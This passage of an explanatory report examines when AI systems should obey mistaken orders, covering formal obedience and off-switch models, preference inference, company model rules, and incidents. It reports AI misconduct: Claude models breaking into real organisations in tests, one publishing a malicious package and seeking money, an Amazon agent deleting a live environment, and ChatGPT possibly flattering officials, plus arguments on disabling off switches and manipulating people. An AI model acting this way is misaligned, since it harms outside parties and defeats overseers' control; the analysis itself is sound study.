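An agent can also correct for the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which shrinks each estimate towards the average and shrinks less reliable estimates more. If true values are standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of s, the agent should multiply the estimate by 1/(1 + s²). An estimate of 3 with s = 1 shrinks to 1.5, while an estimate of 2 with s = 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6, so the option that looked worse becomes the better choice. This adjustment allows for random error but does not reveal a drawback that nobody has thought of.

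How much search is worthwhile also depends on how much the agent knows about its principal's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much an AI can gain by choosing answers according to people's preferences instead of ignoring them:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in the answers' true value, M is the number of comparisons between answers that people have supplied, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given request. K measures how far the AI may depart from what it would have done without knowing people's preferences. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further does not raise the limit. More comparisons still raise it, but slowly. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. In experiments across this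 range, the best results followed the predicted pattern closely, although a large AI model stood in for the people.

A better-informed system might have prevented Knight's losses. One part of Knight's software had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but the program sending the trades never received that information. An agent that understood the purpose of the orders, and could see that they were complete while trades were still going out, would have had good reason to stop.

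Understanding what the user wants is less useful when the user's own belief is false, because the agent then has to recognize the error and act on that knowledge. Shayegani and colleagues found that telling agents to consider the context, or to pause and reflect before each action, made them more careful but left much of the risk. Some agents' actions did not match their reasoning, and others justified a harmful step by citing the user's request.

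## Should an AI carry out an order it has reason to think mistaken?

An agent that spots a mistaken order can obey it, refuse, do what it thinks the person really wants, or explain the problem and wait for an answer. Researchers have worked out which of these options serves the person best under simple assumptions, and much of the disagreement is about whether those assumptions fit real people.

### A robot that learns from orders

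*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a series of orders to a robot, meaning any autonomous system. Both aim for what is best for the person, but only the person knows what that is. The robot learns about it from the orders and is free to disobey them.

Suppose the robot is an agent that books hotels. Every hotel has features, such as its price and its distance from the station. A hotel's value to the person is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight that reflects how much the person cares about it. The agent can see the features but not the weights. If the person keeps ordering the agent to book expensive hotels next to the station, the agent infers that distance matters a lot to them.

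The person sometimes orders the wrong hotel. In the model, the chance of each order depends on its value:

probability of ordering a ∝ exp(value of a / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how erratic the person is. When β is close to zero, they almost always order the best option, and when it is very large, they order almost at random. In this model, serious mistakes are rarer than trivial ones. For example, if there are two hotels and β is 1, the person orders the better one 80% of the time when it is worth 1.39 more than the other, and 94% when it is worth 2.77 more.

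The best possible robot in this model uses all the orders so far to calculate the expected value of each option, then chooses the option with the highest value. Obeying the latest order is always one of its options, so it does something else only when it expects a better result. If its model of the person is correct, it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys, though it will get some individual decisions wrong.

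Milli and colleagues also prove that the two robots behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. A perfectly rational person's order is the best choice under every set of weights that fits their orders, so the robot never has a reason to depart from it. If the person sometimes errs, the robot eventually estimates the weights accurately enough to recognise a bad order. In the long run, such a robot helps erratic people the most, but it takes longer to learn what they want.

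These results depend on the robot considering the right features. Suppose the hotel agent considers only price and distance. A wheelchair user tells it to book a hotel that is more expensive and further away, because the others have steps at the entrance. Neither price nor distance explains the choice, so the agent treats the order as a mistake and books a hotel the person can't enter. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that left out relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots that also considered irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

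A robot can sometimes detect that it is missing features. One simple way to learn from orders is to find the weights that make them most probable. After a single order, a robot using this method should nearly always agree with the person, because some set of weights usually makes the order the best choice. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey the first ten orders and check, for each one separately, whether it could find weights that made it the best choice. If it often could not, it kept obeying instead of relying on its own judgment. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and about as well when they were not.

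The same method ranks the options the same way even if β, the estimate of how erratic the person is, is wrong, because the error scales all the estimated weights up or down together. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should "err on the side of obedience" until their models of people are reliable.

### Letting the person decide

The hotel agent could obey or disobey, but it could not ask. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can ask. The robot is considering an action but is uncertain of the action's value to the person, U. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

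Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action gains the person 10 and a 20% chance that it loses them 20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the person can tell which case it is, they allow the action only when it is good, so proposing it is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. In general, with a rational person,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the average value of proposing the action, and the right side is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is better. The robot therefore has no reason to disable its off switch, and it has a reason to keep it if it thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

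The result is weaker when the person can misjudge the proposal. If they judge it correctly with probability r, whether it is good or bad, proposing it is worth

0.8 × r × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − r) × 20 = 12r − 4

This is more than 4 only if r is above two-thirds. A person who approves everything without reading it gives the robot 4, the same as it would have got by acting at once. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study came close to doing this.

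A robot that is certain an action is good gains nothing by consulting a person who might reject it by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it is sometimes right for a robot not to consult the person. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else in the car. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is fairly certain what it should do and the toddler would be a poor judge of whether it is driving badly.

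A robot can be certain and wrong, but one with too little confidence in its own estimates becomes useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to give the robot as much uncertainty as the evidence warrants, and they find that this trade-off gets harder as the number of possible actions grows. Their game also assumes that the robot can learn about U, the action's utility to the person, only from that person. If the robot had another source of information, it might do better to disable its off switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

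### How good does the AI's evidence have to be?

A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on the AI's confidence. A person orders one of two actions, only one of which is right, and before the order each was equally likely to be right. The person orders the right action 80% of the time. The AI's own evidence points to the right action 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the person's. This time, the evidence favours the action the person did not order.

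Either the person is right and the evidence is wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, or the person is wrong and the evidence is right, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. The chance that the order is right is therefore

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19) = 0.17

If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the AI would do better to override the order. But if its evidence is right only 70% of the time, the chance that the order is right becomes

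(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

and the AI should obey. With equal stakes, the rule is to follow whichever of the two is more reliable.

An AI that is 95% confident in its evidence when only 70% confidence is warranted will override the person every time they disagree. The right action then happens 70% of the time instead of 80%, while the AI believes it has raised the figure to 95%. The hotel agent makes this error because it can't account for a feature it has never considered.

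Whether an AI should override an order also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If 20 of a person's 100 orders are mistaken and the AI's evidence is 95% reliable, the AI will, on average, correctly identify 19 orders as mistaken and wrongly identify 4 sound ones as mistaken. It should still obey an order that the evidence suggests is mistaken if wrongly overriding the person would do more than 4.75 times as much harm as wrongly obeying (19 divided by 4). This calculation assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the person's, which is often false. An AI that learned the facts from the person will tend to share their false beliefs, so its agreement is weak evidence that the order is sound.

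### Is it a mistake or a preference?

These models mostly treat human error as random. Random errors average out over many orders, but a bias does not, so it can look like a preference. If a manager always allows too little time for projects because of the planning fallacy, an agent that expects only random errors may conclude that the manager likes tight deadlines.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem goes very deep. They describe a person by a goal R and a "planner" p, which is whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including all the person's biases. What an observer sees is only the result:

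behaviour = p(R)

For any behaviour and any goal, some planner would turn that goal into that behaviour. For example, if a shop manager regularly orders more stock than the shop can sell, at least three explanations fit everything the manager does.

| What the manager wants | How the manager chooses |
|---|---|
| High profits | Sensibly, except for overestimating demand |
| To place exactly the orders they place | Perfectly |
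| Low profits | By working against their own goal, while overestimating demand |

More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. This includes what the manager would say about their goals, since speaking is behaviour. Someone who wanted low profits and always worked against that wish would say they wanted high ones.

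Scientists usually choose among so many explanations by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The idea that the manager wants to do whatever they do requires little more than a description of the behaviour. The sensible explanation also has to specify where the goal ends and the bias begins, which probably takes a lot of extra information. The idea that the manager works against their own goal is hardly longer than the sensible one, because it only reverses both the goal and the planner. Preferring the simplest explanation therefore doesn't rule out the absurd ones and may even favour one of them.

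This argument is only partly proven. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the theorems cover only languages that can express operations such as "reverse the goal" briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with mostly qualitative support, that the sensible explanation is longer.

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, which the two call normative assumptions. An AI could also use such assumptions, for example that people usually mean what they say about their goals, or that an act is probably a mistake if the person would take it back after learning a relevant fact. A designer can state and defend these assumptions, even though no amount of data about behaviour could establish them.

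People would still disagree about some cases. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais choices, which can produce the kind of reversal that Ellis and Huang's agents learned to repeat. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An AI that treated the reversal as an error would be taking a side in that disagreement.

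### What a known bias can reveal

A person's bias does less damage to an AI's inference about their goal if the AI knows about the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. A program tried to work out each simulated person's goal from their behaviour.

When the program knew the bias exactly, a biased person's actions often revealed more about their goal than a perfectly rational person's did. In one test, a driver approached a slower car on a motorway, and the program had to identify which of four goals the driver had, based on how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned far ahead merged between two other cars whatever their goal. Short-sighted drivers merged only if they cared little about speed, and otherwise left the road to overtake. A driver who planned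 three steps ahead gave the program half of the information it needed to identify the goal, while one who planned seven steps ahead gave it less than 1%.

A wrong model of the person did far more harm. When the program assumed that biased people made only random slips, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they never consider a larger one further off. A program that assumes random slips would infer that they like the small reward about as much as the large one. In many cases, modelling the right kind of bias was enough to get much better results, even if the estimate of its strength was wrong.

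Chan and colleagues used only simulated people, because nobody can look up a real person's true goal to check the answer. Their results do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, since the programmers specified the bias rather than having the program infer it from behaviour. Psychologists can identify biases such as the planning fallacy because they ask questions with known answers and assume that people are trying to get them right. That assumption seems safe for students predicting when they will finish a thesis, but it is less safe for a manager, who may promise an early date to please a client.

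### Are there error-free preferences to find?

All these methods assume that a person has a true preference underneath the errors. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden questioned this in 2016, when they criticised a common approach in behavioural economics that they call preference purification. Economists who use it try to work out what a person would choose with full information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control, and then treat that choice as what the person really wants.

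Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that this assumes a rational agent inside each person, whose wishes are distorted by psychology. They find no good evidence that such an agent exists. Suppose people in a cafeteria choose cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Someone with perfect reasoning might still feel more like cake when they see it first. They would have made no error, so correcting errors would not reveal a single preference.

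This objection is strong for tastes that depend on how someone presents the options, but weaker for beliefs that are plainly true or false. The shopkeeper who believes that rivals change their prices every second is wrong, whatever the shopkeeper's deepest preferences may be. An agent can point out the mistake and ask whether the order still stands, without any theory of what the shopkeeper would want if fully rational. Many of the errors principals make fall between these cases. A traveller who underestimates how bad a thirty-hour layover will be is wrong about a fact, but the fact concerns their own future feelings, and an AI may have little basis for contradicting them.

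### The case against paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good and without their consent. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against it in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may use force to prevent harm to others but not to protect a competent adult from themselves. One of his cases is close to principal error. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, Mill thought it was right to pull them back, because they do not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, he thought they should be warned and then left to decide.

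People also tend to know more about their own lives than anyone advising them. The wheelchair user, for example, knows about the steps that the agent is unaware of. An AI company's view of what is good for people may also affect everyone who uses its models, whereas a person who overrides a friend's decision affects only that friend. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's rules for its models, argues that if OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

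Milli and colleagues argued that a robot should not blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that, by the same logic, a robot that served people's preferences as well as possible "would take control away from an irrational human". In their model, a robot could even gain by changing what people do. If it assigns a small probability to the idea that whatever people pursue after being manipulated is what they wanted all along, it could manipulate them into pursuing something very easy to achieve. The possible gain may be large enough to outweigh the small probability.

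An assistant may still have good reason to disobey an order. Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey commands that would put their handlers in danger. In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) propose something similar for robots. Their robot would have some permanent aims, such as keeping people safe, and would work out what a person wants now and how they expect to get it. If the person's plan conflicted with a permanent aim, the robot would look for another way to meet the request and, if necessary, refuse.

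They apply this to Mohammed, a care home resident with breathing problems and depression who misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax by fetching his bag from another room. The robot offers him chewing gum instead, and when he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants a cigarette. It apologises, explains that it can't help with that, and suggests meditating or talking to a nurse.

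A guide dog's refusal is easier to justify because the handler doesn't want to be hit by a car, can't see it coming, and has no time to discuss it. Mohammed knows that smoking is bad for him, and if he wants to do it anyway, he has made no error. The home's ban gives the robot a separate reason to refuse, based on the rules of a shared building rather than his own good. The robot may also be wrong about what he wants. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might hold a phone he wants to use for entertainment, and that their proposal assumes he shares the robot's goal of protecting his health. They describe a design but did not test how residents would react to it.

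### Objecting and then complying

An AI that doubts an order can also explain why and then do what the person decides. The person hears the AI's evidence but keeps the authority to decide, and if they go ahead, the AI still carries out their order faithfully.

The earlier example can also show how objecting compares with obeying silently and with overriding the order. Of every 100 orders, 80 are right and 20 are mistaken. An AI with 95% reliable evidence will object to four of the right orders and 19 of the mistaken ones. With 70% reliable evidence, it will object to 24 of the right orders and 14 of the mistaken ones. Suppose that people withdraw half of the mistaken orders the AI objects to and a quarter of the right ones it objects to.

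| What the AI does when it disagrees | Right actions per 100 with 95% reliable evidence | Right actions per 100 with 70% reliable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys silently | 80 | 80 |
| Overrides the person | 95 | 70 |
| Objects, then does as the person decides | 88.5 | 81 |

Objecting gives up some of the benefit when the AI's evidence is excellent, but it avoids the loss when the evidence is worse than the AI thinks. Objecting is therefore attractive as long as nobody can verify how reliable an AI's doubts are.

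The figures for objecting depend on how people react, and those used here are only illustrative. Objecting has the same effect as overriding if people withdraw every order the AI questions, and the same effect as silent obedience if they ignore every objection. With 70% reliable evidence, objecting helps only if people withdraw mistaken orders at least 1.7 times as readily as right ones (24 divided by 14). Repeating a question adds nothing if the person answers it from the same false belief, as the traveller did about sleeping in airports. A useful objection gives the person a fact they did not have, such as how often rivals change their prices.

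Objections also take time. In the example, the less reliable AI would interrupt 38 of every 100 orders, and most of those orders would be right. People who hear that many false alarms may soon stop listening, so an AI should save its objections for cases where a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to undo. Whether this works in practice depends heavily on how well AI systems choose when to ask, which some researchers have tested.

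### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted versions of the middle course. In the October 2025 version of its published rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may "politely push back" against a request that seems to go against the user's best interests but respects the user's final decision. In Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Askell and Carlsmith likewise ask Claude to behave like a good professional, who points out when a plan seems mistaken and leaves the decision to the person in charge.

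| Situation | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| The order may contain a slip, such as a missing "not" | Ask before doing anything costly | Look for the most plausible meaning, and ask if it is truly ambiguous |
| The order is clear but seems unwise | Push back, then respect the user's decision | Raise concerns, then respect the user's decision |
| A step would be hard to undo | Prefer a reversible method, and agree on it with the user | Consider pausing for confirmation just before the step |
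| Something outside the agreed task would help the user | Ask for approval first | Stay within what the user authorised |

Under a separate rule in OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should treat an instruction it suspects is mistaken as not applicable, and typically ignore it. OpenAI limits the broad freedom to disobey that this would otherwise give by adding that, if the user may have made a mistake, the model should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences. The examples are a forgotten "not" and contradictory details that suggest the user mistyped or misremembered something. The rule therefore mainly covers slips in the instruction, while the advice about pushing back covers false beliefs and poor goals.

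In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. The agent offers to show them the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. If the user has misjudged which emails they will need, they can recover them from the archive. The agent can take these precautions without knowing whether the order is mistaken, as long as it knows that a mistake would be hard to undo.

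OpenAI says a model must not go beyond what it and the user have agreed it may do, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. For example, a model may advise someone on how to handle a conflict with a colleague, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative. This rules out the robot that overrides its owner because it has a better idea of what they want. OpenAI also warns against asking users to confirm trivial actions, which could teach them to approve everything automatically.

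OpenAI and Anthropic differ more over refusal. OpenAI tells its models to refuse a request only when the chain of command requires it. This chain ranks OpenAI's fixed rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. Anthropic gives Claude more room to decline openly, as a conscientious objector, when it thinks a task is wrong. But an unwise order is not necessarily unethical. When a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to weigh the person's welfare against their autonomy and generally to favour autonomy. They also advise Claude to raise concerns before starting a task, because abandoning it halfway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting.

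Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, which it continues to revise. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in September 2025 clarified how models should handle mistaken instructions, and another in August 2026 clarified how they should handle false or unsupported premises. The later change is closer to the shopkeeper's problem, in which the wording of the order was clear but the belief behind it was false.

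Under either company's rules, the agent should tell the shopkeeper that few rivals change their prices every second, and that checking that often would slow down the data service for its other customers. If the shopkeeper insists, their right to run the shop as they like isn't enough reason to comply, because the mistake would also harm those customers. OpenAI asks its models to prefer methods that cause little disruption to people other than the user, and Anthropic asks Claude to weigh harm to third parties. The agent could therefore offer to check once an hour, and would have good reason to decline to check every second.

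## How do human and machine error divide in real incidents?

Investigators of a real incident have to work out what the person and the AI were told, using emails, logs and testimony often supplied by people with a stake in the answer. In an experiment, researchers already know this because they gave the instructions. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public documentation to ask what people ordered, what the AI did, what each party knew, and which single change would have prevented the harm.

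### The cancelled humanities grants

In early April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, museums and other organisations. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut spending, chose which grants to cancel, partly by using ChatGPT. McMahon (2026), the federal judge who heard the resulting lawsuits, described how they did it in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

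An executive order had directed agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated the grants made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. Justin Fox, one of the DOGE employees, then pasted short descriptions of the "not applicable" grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation of less than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. According to the American Historical Association's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which argues one side of the case, he submitted 1,162 descriptions. That matches the spreadsheet rows McMahon cites.

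ChatGPT answered yes for a new edition of the laws of ancient Rome and for a whaling museum that had described its planned exhibition as "inclusive". It answered yes for talks about Chinese American veterans but no for a programme in which veterans in West Texas would discuss war literature. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had guessed what the officials wanted and supplied it, which would be a form of sycophancy. Nobody tested this, and the words "at all" alone may explain many of the odd answers.

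Fox agreed with some of the ChatGPT answers that the plaintiffs objected to most. When lawyers asked why a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI, he said, "It's focused on a singular race." The government could not identify a case in which he had disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation and kept the grant.

NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, objected, although he did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the explanation showed no connection to DEI, but that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh rejected McDonald's recommendation.

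A clear definition of DEI would have changed many of the labels, but the counts suggest that it would have saved few grants.

| Grants awarded under President Biden | Cancelled | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as DEI | 1,057 | 0 |
| Not labelled as DEI | about 420 | about 40 |

McMahon reports that 1,057 grants were flagged, about 1,477 were on the lists to cancel, and 40 or so survived. The 1,057 includes grants flagged by NEH staff as well as those flagged by ChatGPT, so it is not a count of ChatGPT's answers. The figure of 420 is the difference between 1,477 and 1,057, and the American Historical Association gives it as "roughly 400". The figure of zero comes from Cavanaugh's testimony that no grant related to DEI could be kept.

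The officials therefore also cancelled about 91% of the grants without the label. If the 1,057 labelled grants had not been labelled and the officials had cancelled them at the same rate, they would have kept roughly 90 of them. This is only a rough estimate, because the officials might have kept more or fewer grants if they had started from a different list.

The officials used a careless instruction to carry out a policy they intended. McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate". According to the American Historical Association, Cavanaugh testified that the officials presumed the remaining grants were wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. Even a supporter of that policy can think it was a mistake to label Roman law as DEI. But most of the cancellations were not principal errors, even if the policy was wrong, because better information about the grants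 would not have changed the officials' minds. The officials may also have believed they had the authority to cancel the grants, which would be a principal error about the law.

In May 2026, McMahon ruled that they lacked this authority, and that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. Collins (2026), in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, reported that she permanently barred the government from terminating the grants, and that it was not yet clear whether the government would appeal. The government's lawyers had argued that the cuts lawfully carried out the president's directives, and that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument".

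She did not rule that officials may never use AI to review grants, or that a new administration must keep its predecessor's priorities for future grants. She also did not decide the plaintiffs' claim that the process was "arbitrary and capricious", which was the part of the case closest to a complaint about carelessness. Her free speech ruling did not depend on whether the labels made sense.

Leaving the decision to McDonald would probably have saved many of the grants his staff had rated "not applicable", but he was already preparing to cancel others they had flagged. If McMahon is right about the law, only a legal review with the power to stop the letters would have prevented all the cancellations.

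### The Kiro agent at Amazon

Much less is public about an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in December 2025. The *Financial Times* based its account on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Standard's summary, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon published a reply the next day.

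| | *Financial Times* | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | "User error", specifically misconfigured access controls |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Reach | A system used by customers | One service, for tracking costs, in one of 39 regions |
| Other incidents | At least one more involving AI tools | "Entirely false" that a second event affected AWS |

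In the disagreement in the last row, Amazon may be denying only that the other incident affected AWS, not that it happened. According to Gizmodo, the incident did not affect any "customer-facing AWS service".

Both accounts of the cause can be true. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs approval from two people before it pushes changes. This time it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. That explains how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon says the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. Any tool or person can be given too much access, but a conventional tool would have deleted the environment only if somebody had told it to.

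Deleting and rebuilding an environment is routine in software work and would have been harmless on a test system. Whether Kiro made a mistake depends on what the engineers asked for and whether it could tell that customers were using the system. Neither fact is public, and according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon never published its internal report on the cause. If the engineers assumed that Kiro would stop for approval, letting it proceed was a principal error. Both sides also have reasons to slant their accounts, since Amazon wants people to use Kiro and some of its engineers reportedly resented the pressure to use it instead of rival tools.

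Requiring a second person's approval would probably have prevented the interruption whichever explanation is correct, because a colleague might have noticed the excessive permissions or the plan to delete. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

### The tests that were connected to the internet

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests its hacking ability with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations instead. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and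 Irregular, the company that provided the exercises, and neither company knew. Anthropic had also not limited where the models could look.

This began as a principal error, since Anthropic held a false belief and passed it on to its models. In July 2026 it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the fault was mostly in the test setup. It revised that judgment in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also reported a fourth incident. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now also blamed the models for biased reasoning and for recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task.

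Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It found the real company and recognised that it was real, but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise and gained access to a database of several hundred records. An internal research model lost its intended target when the test environment shut down, concluded that the whole internet was a replica, and broke into unrelated systems. It stopped when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

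Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. To reach its target, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Publishing there required an email account, and for a while the model looked for a phone number and money to pay for one. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Early in the run it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

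Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, whereas the original model had clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps. Some of that gap may reflect the original model's reasonable trust in Anthropic's earlier statement that there was no internet access, which the copies did not see.

The replays are better evidence because Anthropic could put its models back in roughly the same situation with one fact changed, which investigators can't do with a person.

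| Change made in the replay | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger hints that the system was real | Mythos 5 | No clear change in behaviour |
| A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Mythos 5 | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
| A reminder of which systems were in scope, just before the next action | Mythos 5 | Stopped 90% of the time |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | Mythos 5 | Stopped 40% of the time |
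| Permission to end the task if the environment had failed | Internal research model | Always gave up within four turns of losing its target |

At one point in the run, Mythos 5 said the target might be real in about 88% of replays with the stronger hints, up from about 11%, yet it remained about as likely to go ahead. Its false belief therefore does not fully explain what it did. The percentages are approximate because the replays began partway through each run and often used simulated responses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute that supports this conclusion, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions.

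Disconnecting the machines would have prevented all four incidents. A model that stopped at the first good evidence of a real target would have prevented most of the harm, even if the machines had stayed connected. The harm required both errors, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of it.

### What incident counts can and cannot show

A database of incidents might show how common such errors are. The MIT AI Incident Tracker comes close. It uses a language model to sort reports from the public AI Incident Database by cause. An incident has a human cause if it results from a person's decision or action, and an AI cause if it results from the system's. Either kind of incident is unintentional if the outcome was unexpected.

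The number of incidents coded as human and unintentional would still be a poor measure of principal errors. It would include programming bugs and mistakes by people who were not directing the AI, and it could miss a principal error that an agent carried out faithfully if the coder treated the agent's action as the cause. Coders working from Anthropic's July account of the Claude incidents would probably have chosen a human cause, while coders working from the September account of the same events might have chosen the AI. Coding the Kiro case would require deciding whether to believe Amazon's account.

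Databases built from public reports also miss whatever nobody notices or discloses. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic missed the fourth incident in its first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, and later widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Few organisations that use AI agents could search their records on that scale, and if an agent smoothly carried out a mistaken order, the records would show nothing unusual.

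### Is "human error" an explanation?

Many safety researchers would object to dividing blame between humans and machines. Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents in aviation and other industries, argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding "Human Error"* that human error is a symptom of trouble deeper in a system and should be the start of an investigation. People usually do what makes sense to them given their goals, knowledge and focus of attention. An investigator who stops at "the operator made a mistake" has not explained why the action seemed sensible, and the next operator may well do the same.

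Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the machine, even if they had little control over it. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her account, the person takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

The Kiro case fits both arguments well. Calling the incident "user error" blames an employee, but other people at Amazon presumably decided how permissions worked and whether an agent could inherit them. Amazon responded by changing the system to require peer review, which suggests that one person's carelessness was not the whole problem.

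In the grants case, the government tried to shift the blame from people to the machine, and McMahon did not let it. Dekker's argument also explains less here, because Fox and Cavanaugh designed the process themselves rather than being operators caught in somebody else's bad design, and McDonald told them in writing that some of the explanations did not justify a cancellation.

The Claude incidents show a different risk, because Anthropic's first account was too easy on the models. In July, the company followed what it called a "blameless postmortem culture" and approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This works well with people, who report mistakes more freely when they don't expect punishment. But the faults in the models' reasoning became clear only when Anthropic examined their behaviour as closely as its own setup.

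"Human error" is therefore a poor place to end an investigation, but principal error is still a useful description because it identifies a particular mistake to fix. Anthropic falsely believed that its machines were offline, for example, and the remedy for that is to check the connection. Identifying the error does not establish who deserves blame. A badly designed system may have made it almost inevitable, though somebody usually chose that design and may have made errors in doing so.

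Hindsight makes it harder to judge how human and machine error divide in an incident. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out think it was more predictable than people who don't. Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge those involved. In a 1991 experiment by Robert Caplan and colleagues, 112 anaesthetists assessed the care given in cases that had gone wrong. The share who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed only the outcome, from a temporary injury to a permanent one.

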